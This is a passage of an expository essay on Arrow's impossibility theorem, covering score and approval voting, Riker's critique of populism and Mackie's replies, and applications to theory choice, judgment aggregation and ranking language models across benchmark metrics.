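In October 2012, Arrow discussed rated ballots in *Interview with Dr. Kenneth Arrow*, a recording published by The Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting. According to the transcript quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, he described "another possible way of thinking about it, which is not included in my theorem", in which voters call each candidate good, bad or very good rather than just ranking them. He imagined three or four classes and said this "changes the nature of voting".

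Electowiki, a wiki about voting methods, reproduces another exchange on its page *Arrow's impossibility theorem*. The interviewer said that the theorem applies to ranking systems, and Arrow agreed. The interviewer then said that approval voting belongs to a different class, and Arrow replied that this "in effect implies more information". So he accepted that his theorem does not cover ballots of this kind, without withdrawing it or suggesting that its proof was wrong.

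Arrow also said that his theorem shows only that a violation of the conditions could occur: "We're not saying you're always getting a violation". He suggested applying different methods to actual elections to find out which comes closest to meeting the conditions. He strongly criticized plurality voting. He thought that it pushes a country towards two parties, because a party that splits loses, and that it keeps out new ideas much as a few dominant firms keep out new products. But he noted that his theorem does not cover these long-run effects on parties.

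Lawrence, who has long run a website devoted to proving Arrow wrong, quotes these remarks at length. He still concludes that Arrow was an apologist for capitalism and the traditional American method of voting, although Arrow's remarks on plurality suggest otherwise.

Campaigners for score voting took the interview as an endorsement. *Arrow's "impossibility" theorem*, a page on a website that promotes the method, reports that Arrow agreed his theorem does not apply to score voting and thought that a version with three or four levels was probably "the best" system for electing one winner. The first point fits the transcript. The second was an opinion that needed other grounds, since a method can fall outside the theorem's assumptions and still be bad.

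### Does the theorem apply to any voting method?

The campaigners' page traces the point about scores to the economist John Harsanyi in the 1950s, and says that Warren Smith made it again in 2000, as did the economist Claude Hillinger at about the same time. Hillinger went further, arguing that all voting procedures are numerical, since officials add up points or votes, so a theorem about preference orderings cannot apply to any of them. He thought the familiar paradoxes arise because most procedures restrict what voters may express. He favoured letting them vote for or against each candidate or abstain, which amounts to score voting with three levels.

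The claim about restrictions has some merit. Under plurality, the 13 voters in Borda's example who all ranked A last had no way to record this, and A won. But the claim that the theorem applies to no voting procedure is wrong. The Borda count adds up numbers, but each voter's ranking determines those numbers, so they carry no information that the ranking lacks. The same is true of the single vote under plurality. Whether the theorem applies depends on whether two voters with the same ranking can sincerely cast different ballots. They can under approval voting, score voting and Hillinger's own proposal. They cannot under the Borda count or instant-runoff, so the theorem applies to the collective rankings that these methods produce.

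### Whether "good" means the same to everyone

In 2016 the philosopher Michael Morreau objected to grades on the ground that people may set different thresholds, so that one voter's "good" is another's "excellent". The two sets of ballots above show the problem. In the second set, voter 3's grades are all one step higher than in the first, and voter 2's are all one step lower. Perhaps nobody's opinion of the candidates differs between the two, and voter 3 was a harsh marker in the first case and voter 2 a generous one. If so, B won in the first case because of the voters' marking habits.

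If voters' thresholds for each grade may differ to any extent, their grades tell us no more about their opinions than their rankings do. A method meant to reflect those opinions must then treat two sets of ballots alike whenever they give the same rankings, and Morreau proved that a result closely related to Arrow's theorem then holds. Balinski and Laraki were aware of the difficulty and insisted that voters must share a "common language" of grades, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they never defined this precisely. A common language plays the same role for grades as comparisons between people do in Sen's framework.

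The economist Eric Maskin doubts that elections can meet this requirement. In a radio transcript posted to a discussion group (Shentrup 2017, *Eric Maskin on Range Voting*), he accepts scores for Olympic diving, which has "well-defined criteria", but finds it "not so clear how you judge candidates". Voters disagree about what makes a good mayor, but median grading requires only that when two of them call a candidate good, they are expressing roughly the same degree of approval, whatever their reasons. People may partly meet this weaker requirement, as they seem to with hotel ratings. Morreau's theorem assumes that people's thresholds for each grade may differ widely, so it is less of a problem for grading where people have learned to grade in similar ways. How similar thresholds are across a large electorate is an empirical question.

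### Stretching the scale

Voters who share a scale may still change how they use it when the list of candidates changes. Three voters who rank ABC score A, B and C 10, 9 and 0. Two voters who rank BCA score them 0, 10 and 5. These are the same rankings as in the earlier example, where C was a spoiler under the Borda count.

| | Three voters | Two voters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With C: A | 10 | 0 | 30 |
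| With C: B | 9 | 10 | 47 |
| With C: C | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Without C: A | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Without C: B | 0 | 10 | 20 |

B wins by 47 to 30 when C is on the ballot. If C withdraws and nobody changes the other scores, B still wins. But the three voters who prefer A may now stretch their scores to fill the scale, giving A 10 and B 0. A then wins by 30 to 20, so C's withdrawal has changed the winner.

Score voting does not violate the restated IIA, because B's scores differ between the two elections. The condition restricts only what officials do with the scores, and the reversal comes from how voters choose them.

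Stretching also removes the comparison between people that allowed the escape from impossibility. Suppose voters always give 10 to the best candidate on the list and 0 to the worst, and place the others in proportion. Multiplying one voter's utilities by a hundred would then not change that voter's ballot. Sen proved that impossibility remains in this case. Totals of stretched scores meet the other conditions, so IIA must fail when applied to the utilities behind the ballots. It fails because B's score depends on how bad C is.

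When voters in a two-candidate election use the whole scale, giving one candidate 10 and the other 0, score voting gives the same result as majority voting. So do approval voting and median grading if voters do the equivalent. Holliday and Pacuit's argument then applies whatever the ballot format, so a majority cycle still guarantees a spoiler.

Cohen makes a similar point in *Approval Voting Is A Bad Idea*. A voter who approves both Alice and Bob in a larger field may still prefer one of them, and so would not be indifferent in a race between the two. A critic replies that nobody who studies approval voting assumes voters have only two levels of preference. Researchers give each simulated voter numerical utilities, model how those voters would fill in their ballots, and compare the results. This is a reasonable way to judge how well approval voting works on average. But it allows for voters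 redrawing the line between approval and disapproval when the field changes, and in that case a losing candidate can still affect who wins.

Score voting and median grading logically escape Arrow's theorem, since their inputs are not rankings and they meet his conditions restated for scores and grades. How much this helps in practice depends on the voters. Diving judges who score each dive against a written standard have no reason to change their marks when a competitor withdraws, so for them the escape is probably almost complete. In a contested election under score voting, a voter who scores the two leading candidates 10 and 9 has only a tenth of the influence between them that she would have if she scored them 10 and 0, and many voters will notice that they have this reason to exaggerate.

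### Exaggerating

Voters have the same incentive when the list of candidates stays fixed, but this is tactical voting, which Arrow's conditions do not address. In the example with C on the ballot, the three voters who score B at 9 like A best. If two of them lower B to 0, B's total falls from 47 to 29, and A wins with 30. Gibbard's general theorem implies that a different scale would not remove every such opportunity.

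Lawrence asks how voters under approval voting should decide which candidates to approve. The nine-voter election suggests part of an answer. The last voter can help B beat A while still supporting C, his favourite, whom he had to abandon under plurality. He still has to guess who the serious contenders are, because if C had a chance of winning, approving B might make C lose.

Median grades reduce the effect of some kinds of exaggeration. In the table of verbal grades, voter 3 calls B terrible, but calling B poor or acceptable would also leave B's median at good. But voter 1, whose favourite is A, can change the result by lowering B from good to terrible. B's median then falls to terrible, A and C tie on acceptable, and A wins the tiebreak. If voter 3 expects this, he can raise C from acceptable to excellent. C's median then rises to good, and C, voter 1's last choice, wins.

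## Whether the theorem discredits majority rule: Riker and his critics, from 1982

By 1980, social choice theorists had shown that majority preferences can cycle, that sensible rules can elect different winners from the same rankings, and that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. The American political scientist William Riker used these results to make an argument about democracy. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he attacked what he called populism, the view that public policy should be whatever the people as a body want, and that people are free when their wishes are law. Riker taught at the University of Rochester, and many of the political scientists he trained took up his approach.

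### Riker's argument

Riker started from the variety of voting methods. According to Patty and Penn in *The Debates Surrounding Social Choice*, he found that many sets of preferences produce different winners under different commonly used methods. The winner then depends on the method as well as on what the voters want.

Riker used Arrow's theorem to answer a possible populist reply, that we should simply pick the fairest method. A rule that meets Arrow's other conditions sometimes yields no collective ordering, and Riker argued that any rule that always yields one gives arbitrary results. In *Can Populism Be Defended?*, Dowding (2006) explains that by "arbitrary" Riker meant that the result cannot reflect the true structure of people's preferences, not that it is random or unpredictable.

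Riker argued that we see only votes, and that votes may be tactical. This objection would apply even if everybody agreed to use the Borda count and to call its winner the people's choice. Whoever decides which options come up, and in what order, can also influence the result. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he wrote that even unmanipulated outcomes are meaningless "because they cannot be distinguished from manipulated ones".

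Riker concluded that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty" (quoted in Ingham, 2013, *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*). He thought the view he called liberalism survives, since it requires only that elections let voters remove officials. He expected the threat of removal to restrain oppressive or inefficient rulers, although he described the voters' power as "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto".

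This conclusion goes well beyond Arrow's theorem, which implies only that a rule must fail for at least one possible profile. Riker needed the failures to be common in actual politics, or at least impossible to tell apart from the successes, so much of the debate is about evidence.

### Lincoln, Douglas and Bell

One of Riker's main cases was the American presidential election of 1860. The Republican Abraham Lincoln won an electoral college majority with just under 40 per cent of the popular vote. Stephen Douglas and John Breckinridge split the Democrats over slavery, and John Bell ran for the new Constitutional Union party. Riker estimated how many voters held each ranking of the four and claimed that majorities cycled among Lincoln, Douglas and Bell, so that each of them could have won under some rule. *1860 and electoral systems* (2008), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, summarises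 the claim. Riker also argued that the Civil War resulted from politicians manipulating which issues were at stake.

Nobody polled voters in 1860, so the rankings are guesswork. Tabarrok and Spector (1999), in *Would the Borda Count Have Avoided the Civil War?*, compared Riker's estimates with the average of estimates they collected from 13 historians. Adding up each set of rankings gives these results.

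| | Riker's estimates | Historians' average |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Lincoln | Lincoln |
| Borda count | Douglas | Douglas |
| Two votes for each voter | Bell | Douglas |
| Douglas against Lincoln | Douglas, 54–46 | Douglas, 58–42 |
| Lincoln against Bell | Lincoln, 54–46 | Bell, 52–48 |
| Bell against Douglas | Bell, 52–48 | Douglas, 58–42 |

Riker's figures do contain a cycle among Lincoln, Douglas and Bell, each of whom beats Breckinridge, and three voting rules elect three different candidates. On the historians' figures, Douglas beats every other candidate. The two sets of figures differ mostly on Lincoln's voters. Riker gave about three quarters of them Bell as their second choice, while the historians gave a small majority of them Douglas. Even on Riker's figures, Douglas would have been the Condorcet winner if 6 per cent of the Lincoln voters assigned to Bell had preferred Douglas.

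The political scientist Gerry Mackie also disputes the cycle. In *Antebellum politics concluded*, a chapter of his book on Riker, he reports that pairwise comparison, the Borda count and three other rules all choose Douglas. He argues that Lincoln won because plurality rule ignored many voters' preference for Douglas over Lincoln, and because of the electoral college, which he says was designed to work against majorities and which supporters of democracy don't have to defend.

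The historians' average is an estimate, as Riker's is, so it does not prove that there was no cycle. But Riker's claim of a cycle rests on a guess about Lincoln voters' second choices, which makes it weak evidence that democracy is incoherent. The case better supports his point about rules, because on either set of figures plurality rule elected Lincoln, who would have lost to Douglas in a two-man race.

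### Votes as evidence

In 1986 Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn, and separately the philosopher Joshua Cohen, objected to Riker's account of populism, which assumed that a populist must define the popular will as whatever a fair voting rule produces. On that definition, problems with voting rules undermine the idea of a popular will. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, reports that Cohen could think of no theorist who defined it that way. A populist can instead say that the common good does not depend on the vote and that voting gives imperfect evidence about it, so voting errors do not make the common good meaningless.

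This revives Condorcet's idea of voting as a search for the right answer. He proved the jury theorem, which concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority vote among three people is right about 65 per cent of the time, and among 101 people about 98 per cent. For more than two options, Christian List and Robert Goodin found in 2001 that even plurality voting picks the correct one fairly reliably, though slightly less so than the Condorcet and Borda methods.

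The jury theorem also implies that if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, large majorities are almost certain to be wrong. It assumes that voters judge independently, which they do not if they all rely on the same newspaper. Mackie adds that the reply leaves most of Riker's case untouched, because if cycles and manipulation were as widespread as Riker thought, votes would be poor evidence of anything, including the common good. The reply refutes the claim that a popular will is meaningless by definition, but it does not settle how badly voting performs.

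### Mackie and the reception drinks

In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie (2003) attacked both Riker's history and Arrow's conditions, above all IIA. His example against IIA is the 2000 election, where the way voters ranked Ralph Nader may be evidence of how they regarded Bush and Gore.

Dowding retells another example, in which the caterer at a reception will serve only one drink. Five guests from the business school rank six drinks with beer first and coffee second. Four from the law school rank coffee first and beer second. Beer wins the Borda count by 41 points to 40. Then four theologians replace the lawyers. They also rank coffee first, but they put beer last because they do not drink alcohol. Five guests still prefer beer to coffee and four prefer coffee to beer, so IIA requires the same collective ranking of the two. Under the Borda count, however, coffee now wins by 40 to 25, which Mackie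 thinks is plainly the better result.

Dowding replies by adding wine, gin, whisky and vodka to the list. The business school ranks them just below beer, and the theologians rank them last, below beer. Beer now wins the Borda count by 61 to 56, although it would still leave the theologians with nothing to drink. They object to alcohol as strongly as before, and only the list has changed. Dowding concludes that the Borda count does not measure how strongly people feel, and that special rights would protect the theologians better than any way of counting rankings.

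Mackie also cites experiments by Todd Davies and colleagues (2006), who showed people sets of individual rankings and asked which option the group should choose. Almost all gave answers that violated IIA, which is good evidence against the claim that the condition is common sense. The result does not settle which rule to adopt once we drop IIA, and the reception shows that the obvious candidate also has faults.

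Even so, a cycle does not make every choice equally good. Mackie imagines 99 voters, of whom one ranks XYZ, 49 rank ZXY and 49 rank YZX. X beats Y by 50 to 49, Y beats Z by 50 to 49, and Z beats X by 98 to 1. This is a majority cycle, but it would be absurd to say that X has as good a claim to win as Z. The Borda count gives Z 147 points, Y 99 and X 51.

### How often majorities cycle

Mackie's main argument is that the problem hardly ever arises, because cycles among the preferences of mass electorates are absent or trivial. An important source for this claim is *Behavioral Social Choice* (2006). Michel Regenwetter and colleagues used statistical models to estimate majority preferences from real data on voters, and found no conclusive evidence of any majority cycle.

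Dowding notes critics' claim that Riker's followers searched nearly 3,000 years of politics and produced about a dozen examples of agenda manipulation. Mackie examined each one and argued either that the manipulation did not take place or that the evidence for it was very weak. Dowding considers this the best part of Mackie's book, but he mentions one good example that Mackie leaves out. In the 1970s Charles Plott and Michael Levine influenced which aircraft a flying club bought by designing the agenda for its vote.

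Theorists used to quote high rates of cycles for very large electorates because they assumed that every ranking is equally likely. Mackie points out that, among such models, this one makes cycles most probable. If people are exactly as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, chance decides which side has the majority, however many people vote. But if 52 per cent of a population prefer A, a random group of 101 people will have a majority for B about a third of the time, while a group of 10,001 will almost never have one. Small leanings therefore settle the result in a large electorate, and a cycle will appear only if the population's leanings form one. Mackie expects this to be rare, because people live in the same world and have many of the same needs.

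Ingham finds this much less reassuring. These studies cover short lists of options, such as the candidates in an election, but a legislature that sets several tax rates or divides a budget has infinitely many options. If the options vary along two or more dimensions and people like compromises, a Condorcet winner almost never exists.

We can see why with five voters placed like the dots on the five-face of a die, each of whom prefers policies closer to his or her own position. The centre beats every other policy, because any move away from it is opposed by a majority of three: the central voter and at least one voter from each pair of opposite corners. If the top right voter moves slightly upwards, the line between that voter and the one at the bottom left no longer passes through the centre. Both then gain if policy moves a small step from the centre towards that line. The top left voter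 gains too, so the centre loses by three votes to two, and no other point beats all its rivals either.

But the options that defeat the centre here all lie very close to it. Theorists describe the range of plausible results with the *uncovered set*. Leaving ties aside, an option belongs to this set if, for every rival, it either beats that rival or beats something else that does. Mackie reports that the set usually shrinks towards the middle as the number of voters grows, and that William Bianco and colleagues found it correctly predicted 93 per cent of the results across various voting experiments. The exception is when voters are only dividing money, where the set includes nearly all the possible divisions.

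The disagreement is partly over the meaning of "cycle". Ingham distinguishes a cycle in majority preferences from a process in which a group adopts a, then b, then c, then a again. Mackie had claimed that laboratory groups falsified the theorems about choices with several dimensions because they settled on stable decisions. But the researchers had deliberately chosen preferences with no Condorcet winner for those groups, so the experiments show how people behave when majority preferences cycle, not that such cycles are rare.

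John Dryzek and List proposed discussion as a remedy in 2003, arguing that it may lead people to see an issue along a single dimension, which makes their preferences single-peaked. Cynthia Farrar and colleagues found a shift in this direction when they studied an organised public discussion. Ingham objects that the participants' preferences already had a Condorcet winner before they began, so the study did not test whether discussion can produce one where there was none.

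### What rare cycles answer

If people's actual preferences produce no majority cycle, majority comparison ranks the options, and Riker cannot use the theorem to show that the majority has no coherent preference on that question. Mackie thinks this is enough, since we need a rule for the situations people are likely to face, not for every conceivable one. This seems right for choices among a few candidates, but the case is much weaker for budgets and taxes.

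The rarity of cycles does not settle which rule we should use, because rules can disagree even when there is no cycle. In the earlier example, 54 voters put the Conservative first and 46 put Labour first, so the Conservative was the Condorcet winner, but Labour won the Borda count. Mackie answers that the common rules tend to agree when researchers apply them to real preferences, so examples like this one are mostly contrived.

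Riker's argument about manipulation needs a separate answer, because voters can report false rankings even when their real ones do not cycle. He argues that because any result might be manipulated, we can trust no result. Dowding compares this to saying that because he did not catch what his wife just said, he can never be sure what she has said. Anyone who manipulates an agenda must also have a good idea of what the voters want, so voters' preferences cannot be as hidden as Riker supposed.

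### Tactical voting that helps

Riker assumed that tactical voting distorts the result. Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, argues that tactical voting usually improves the result. In his models, strategic voters elect the candidate with the highest total utility more often than sincere voters do, under every common rule he has studied. Candidates with broad support attract tactical votes more easily than those with a few passionate supporters and many opponents.

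A small plurality election shows how this can happen. The table gives each voter's utility for each candidate.

| | 4 voters | 3 voters | 2 voters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 10 | 51 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 1 | 32 |

If everyone votes honestly, A wins with four votes. The other five voters can beat A by uniting behind either B or C. C's three supporters like B almost as much, whereas B's two supporters find C hardly better than A. C's supporters therefore have more reason to switch, and if they do, B wins five to four. Tactical voting has then let strength of preference influence the result, even though a plurality ballot doesn't record it.

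Lehtinen also thinks that conditions like IIA tell us little about real elections. A rule may satisfy IIA when everyone votes honestly, but tactical voters take third candidates into account, so the result can still depend on those candidates. His argument requires adding up different people's utilities, which Arrow refused to do, and it concerns only what usually happens. In the earlier Borda example with 54 and 46 voters, both groups voted tactically and elected the majority's last choice.

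### Reasons, removal and control

Some theorists accept that cycles may be common but deny that this is bad for democracy. Nicholas Miller argued in 1983 that cycles help to keep a democracy stable, because those who lose on an issue can hope to win on it later. Bergson and Buchanan had made similar remarks about minorities in the 1950s. Mackie replies that if cycles reach every policy, even extreme ones, voting is little better than a lottery, and if they stay near the centre, few losers have much to hope for.

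Patty and Penn think Riker and Mackie both ask too little of democracy. Riker thinks elections only get rid of bad rulers, while Mackie thinks there is nearly always a best option and any reasonable rule will find it. If Mackie were right, Patty and Penn argue, there would be little need for the rest of democratic politics. When majorities cycle, those who choose A have to explain why they chose it and why they passed over B, which a majority prefers to A. The theorem then shows why public decisions need reasons as well as votes. This explains what a legislature owes the losing side, but it does not make one choice in the cycle correct, since others could give reasons for B.

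Riker's alternative, that democracy need only let voters remove officials, may be the weakest part of his argument. If we can't learn anything about what people want from their votes, it is unclear why votes to remove somebody should be any better. Ingham imagines an election in which officials roll a hundred dice and the incumbent loses only if a challenger wins a majority and every die shows a six. Voters can remove the incumbent, so the election meets Riker's test. Ingham then strengthens the test to require that every majority be able to remove an official for certain. A country in which all the candidates come from one privileged class and want the same unpopular policies still passes this test.

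Dowding defends a modest version of Riker's view, in which elections give politicians a reason to behave well as long as good ones are more likely than bad ones to stay in office. This doesn't require anyone to identify a popular will. But it does assume that voters' judgements affect election results in a fairly regular way, so it does not treat those results as meaningless.

Ingham thinks that Riker's argument counts more against the limited, representative democracy he favoured than against the direct democracy he distrusted. In an assembly of all citizens, any majority can block any proposal, so the members control policy even if their preferences cycle. In a country run by elected officials, citizens control policy only if the officials respond to what citizens want, and Riker tried to do without that idea.

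In *Rule by Multiple Majorities*, Ingham (2019) argues that control does not require a single popular will, since several overlapping majorities can have it at the same time. If any two of three voters can remove an incumbent, for instance, the power of the first two does not cancel the power of the last two. His *Social Choice and Popular Control* uses a game-theoretic model to show that majorities can have this kind of control even when politicians only redistribute money and there is no Condorcet winner. Such control does not mean that every majority gets its way, however, because an incumbent who divides a fixed sum among three voters cannot give each pair all that it could demand.

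## The theorem applied where nobody votes, 1954 to 2026

Riker and his critics argued about what Arrow's theorem means for citizens, but its proof needs only a finite list of orderings and a rule that combines them. Any standard that ranks the options can supply an ordering, so the "individuals" can be the criteria one person uses to compare them. A dictator is then a criterion whose strict ranking of any two options always determines their overall ranking.

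### One person, several criteria

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), the American mathematician Kenneth May tried to explain why one person's preferences can form a cycle. Experimenters had asked people to compare options two at a time and often got cyclical answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, May suggested that people prefer whichever option is better by more criteria, which amounts to a majority vote among the criteria.

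Suppose a manager has three applicants for a job and compares them on three criteria.

| | Years of experience | Test score | Salary requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 12 | 61 | £42,000 |
| Baker | 8 | 85 | £46,000 |
| Clark | 3 | 74 | £38,000 |

Adams beats Baker on experience and salary. Baker beats Clark on experience and test score. Clark beats Adams on test score and salary. A manager who always prefers the applicant who wins on more criteria will therefore prefer Adams to Baker, Baker to Clark, and Clark to Adams. This is Condorcet's cycle with criteria in place of voters.

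May reinterpreted Arrow's theorem as a reason to expect such cycles whenever criteria conflict. He used this to argue against utility theory, which assumes transitive preferences. His conclusion goes somewhat further than the theorem, because a person can avoid cycles by giving up a different condition. The manager could, for instance, decide by test scores alone.

She could also use the numbers in the table instead of the rankings. If a year of experience is worth £2,000 to her and a test point £600, Baker is worth £21,000 more than his salary, Adams £18,600 and Clark £12,400. Arrow's objection to adding up different people's utilities does not apply to the manager, because the valuations are all her own, although she may still struggle to put a price on honesty.

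In a 1986 book with Hervé Raynaud, Arrow applied his framework to industrial decisions with several criteria. Other writers have applied it to engineering design, and philosophers have asked whether the theorem limits how scientists can combine different kinds of evidence.

### Choosing between scientific theories

The largest debate of this sort concerns how scientists choose between theories. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed five criteria for a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that two scientists can accept all five and still rationally choose different theories because they weigh the criteria differently, so there is no neutral algorithm for choosing.

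In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, the philosopher Samir Okasha (2011) treated Kuhn's criteria as Arrow's individuals and the rival theories as the alternatives. He argued that a rule for choosing theories should meet each of Arrow's conditions. It should work however the criteria rank the theories, and it should rank one theory above another if every criterion does. No criterion should override all the others, and the ranking of two theories should not depend on how either compares with a third. If we accept these conditions and there are at least three theories, Arrow's theorem implies that no acceptable rule exists. Kuhn thought there were too many acceptable algorithms, whereas Okasha's argument suggests there are none. Okasha considers this a worse problem, since we cannot solve it by adding requirements or by allowing rational scientists to disagree.

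Kuhn's examples are mostly choices between two theories, such as oxygen and phlogiston, and a majority of criteria can decide between two. But scientists often compare more than two. For example, if x and y are correlated, x may cause y, y may cause x, or something else may cause both.

A strict empiricist might accept a dictator, letting fit with the data decide between theories and using simplicity only to break ties. Okasha objects that data contain measurement errors. A theory flexible enough to fit every error will predict new data badly, so even someone who cares only about accuracy has a reason to give simplicity some weight.

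Okasha prefers Sen's solution, which is to use more information than rankings provide. Bayesians do this when they multiply a theory's prior probability (how plausible it was before the evidence) by its likelihood (how probable the evidence would be if the theory were true).

| | Prior | Likelihood, case 1 | Product, case 1 | Likelihood, case 2 | Product, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
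| Theory 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

In both cases the prior favours theory 1 and the likelihood favours theory 2, but the overall ranking reverses. Arrow's IIA forbids this, while Sen's version of the condition allows it because the numbers have changed. Okasha proves that the numbers are essential here. Bayesian inputs must be probabilities, which restricts the domain, but even with this restriction the impossibility would still hold if only the rankings counted.

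Jacob Stegenga (2015) replied that richer information does not solve the problem for theory choice. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, sees little real disagreement, since he had already said that the solution works only in some cases. Statisticians can measure a model's fit and count its parameters, but there is no unit for measuring fruitfulness. The solution therefore suits routine statistical work better than the scientific revolutions that interested Kuhn. Where it does work, many rules satisfy the conditions, so Kuhn's problem of choosing among them returns.

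### Criteria that cannot change their minds

The philosopher Susan Hurley had raised a different objection in 1985, when she discussed people who weigh several moral values. A person can come to rank the same options differently, but a moral criterion cannot, so Hurley concluded that a procedure for weighing moral reasons does not need an unrestricted domain.

Morreau makes a similar point about theories in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* (2013) and in a direct reply to Okasha. If Copernicus's astronomy is simpler than Ptolemy's, it could not have been otherwise, because simplicity depends only on the theories' content. Fit with the data can vary, because the data might have been different, but only within limits. Every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term is zero, so the best line can never fit the data better than the best parabola.

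Morreau illustrates how much this matters with a simplified model of science that has seven theories. There are 47,293 ways to order seven theories, allowing ties, so with two criteria an unrestricted domain has more than two billion profiles. In his model at most 511 can occur, one for each possible set of data.

Okasha accepted this criticism of unrestricted domain. But he pointed out that impossibility results also hold on many smaller domains, so Morreau still had to show that some acceptable rule exists on this one. Such a rule is easy to find. Suppose x is the simplest of three theories, y is the next simplest and z is the most complex, while accuracy can rank them in any way. A rule that always puts x first and ranks y and z by accuracy always produces an ordering. It satisfies weak Pareto because no theory beats x on simplicity. The ranking of any two theories depends only on how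 the criteria rank those two. Neither criterion is a dictator, since y stays below x even when it is more accurate, and z can rank above y even though it is less simple.

Arrow's conditions are therefore compatible here, but no scientist should use this rule, because it keeps x in first place even if the data refute it. Okasha reports a more general result by the economist John Weymark. If there are two criteria without ties and one has a fixed ranking, some rules meet Arrow's conditions, but among any three theories there is always a pair that one criterion decides alone. Morreau is right that Arrow's theorem does not apply, but this does not give scientists a good way to choose between theories using rankings alone.

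The rule above uses simplicity to compare x with y and accuracy to compare y with z. Neutrality, the condition from the single-profile theorems, rules this out. Morreau proves that no rule can satisfy neutrality, weak Pareto and non-dictatorship if the theories are varied enough that every pattern of rankings occurs for some three of them. He constructs an example with twelve theories but leaves open whether real science has this much variety. He also doubts that neutrality is always reasonable, since simplicity may deserve more weight in physics than in ecology.

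Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, defends unrestricted domain on practical grounds. The simplicity of particular theories may be fixed, but scientists want a rule they can reuse for other theories. Likewise, the manager will want to use her method for next year's applicants. This requirement differs from Arrow's because it allows the alternatives to change.

Boyer-Kassem's own proposal is to grade theories instead of ranking them and to combine the grades by Balinski and Laraki's majority judgment. He imagines an astronomer around 1600 who gives these grades:

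| | Accuracy | Consistency with accepted physics | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | good | good | fair |
| Copernicus | good | bad | very good |

Both medians are "good", and Ptolemy wins the tiebreak because his other grades are closer together. If simplicity counts twice, Copernicus wins. Two astronomers who agree on every grade can therefore choose different theories, as Kuhn said. The proposal requires "good" to mean the same for simplicity as for accuracy, just as Balinski and Laraki need it to mean the same for every voter.

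### Judgments that contradict each other

Arrow's framework also influenced the study of *judgment aggregation*, where a group decides which of several linked statements are true. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to the problem in 1986. Their 2004 paper *The Many as One* discusses a court that must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. A case with three judges shows the difficulty.

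| | Was there a contract? | Did the defendant breach its terms? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for liability and rejects liability itself. The outcome depends on whether the court votes on the reasons or on the result. Condorcet's cycle has the same structure if we treat "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "A is better than C" as linked statements. Theorists have proved impossibility results closely resembling Arrow's for combining judgments. The judges do vote, but on what is true, and they need not prefer any outcome.

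### Ranking language models

Developers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and often measure several things at once. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treat each of these metrics as a voter and each model as a candidate. Their main data come from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, for which the evaluation framework HELM records accuracy, running time and the length of the output. Here are the results for three older models on formal logic:

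| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy is better, as are shorter times and lengths. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The researchers searched through combinations of metrics and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

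Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but adding a model can reverse the order of two others. On high school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until the researchers added Llama 2. Similar reversals occurred in 44 subjects. The paper treats this as a violation of IIA, although strictly it is a spoiler effect.

Gordienko and colleagues keep Arrow's other conditions and relax unrestricted domain. They argue that metrics behave in systematic ways, so a benchmark does not need a rule for every conceivable profile. They consider three restrictions, each of which ensures that pairwise majority voting produces an ordering (the first two require an odd number of metrics):

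- The rankings are single-peaked, as in Black's theorem.
- The rankings are group-separable, meaning that any three or more models divide into two groups, and each metric ranks one group entirely above the other.
- Any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

The researchers tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. In 46.5 per cent of them, at least one restriction held on all 57 subjects. The restrictions are sufficient but not necessary for majority voting to produce an ordering, so it can produce one even when they fail. It produced an ordering in about 94 per cent of the profiles for individual subjects, compared with 67 per cent for random rankings.

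How often majorities cycled depended on the metrics. Majorities never cycled with three measures of accuracy, which capture nearly the same thing and leave little to reconcile. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, majority voting produced an ordering in only 81 per cent of profiles. On OpenML, a different collection of tests, it produced one for 40 of 80 datasets, and on 21 others one model still beat all the rest. When no model beats all the rest, the paper recommends shortlisting the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside it.

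The paper works with rankings partly because some criteria, such as how easy a model is to interpret, have no meaningful units. Time and length do, and Okasha noted that Arrow's conditions can be met when each criterion has a true zero and its own unit. For example, dividing each model's accuracy by its time and its length gives scores of 1.13 for GPT-4, 0.98 for GPT-3.5 and 0.77 for Qwen1.5, so the cycle disappears. Changing seconds to milliseconds would divide every score by a thousand and leave the order unchanged. But dividing by time twice, to give it more weight, changes the scores to 2.31, 2.38 and 2.39 and reverses the order. As with scientific theories, better information replaces Arrow's problem with Kuhn's, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give speed.

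### Arguing for the conditions each time

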